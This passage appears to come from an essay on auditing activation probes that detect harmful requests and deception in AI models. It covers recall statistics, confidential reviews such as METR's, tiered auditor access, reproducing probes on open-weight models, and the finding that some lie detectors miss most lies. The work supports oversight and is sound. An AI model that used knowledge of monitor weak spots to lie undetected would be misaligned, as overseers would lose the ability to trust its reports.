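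An auditor wouldn't need a huge test for this. If a probe caught 160 of 200 harmful requests, its recall would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin covers only chance, so the result could be much further from the truth if the 200 requests were unlike those that real attackers send. For this reason, the auditor should choose the requests and describe how.

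Confidential reviews have worked for other safety claims. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it saw five passages that were not in the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark every conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. An auditor could review a probe in the same way and publish the probe's error rates and the limits of the auditor's access, but not the probe itself.

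Companies can also grant many levels of access between full and none. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from a British defence and security think tank, draws on workshops and consultation with 39 experts and describes the risks of different types of access and ways to reduce them. For activation monitoring, a company could let auditors work on its premises, or give them an interface that returns the probe's score and lets them turn the probe off.

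### What open weights let outsiders reproduce

Outsiders don't need permission to study an open-weight model such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. They can download it, read its activations, train a probe and compare results with and without the probe. UK AISI repeated Apollo Research's deception work this way and corrected its recall figure. Other researchers have computed persona vectors in models that Anthropic never used, which is good evidence that the procedure works beyond the original two.

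A developer that releases a model's weights may also offer the model through its own website, with classifiers, instructions and account checks that aren't in the download. If the company runs a probe on its own service, the probe doesn't protect anyone from a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

Open models are still useful for judging claims about closed ones because they show roughly what to expect from a method. In some tests with a strict limit on false alarms, lie detectors on open models have missed most lies. If a company announced that a deception probe on its closed model caught 99% of lies, the difference could come from a better probe or an easier test. Anyone checking the claim should ask to see the test cases.
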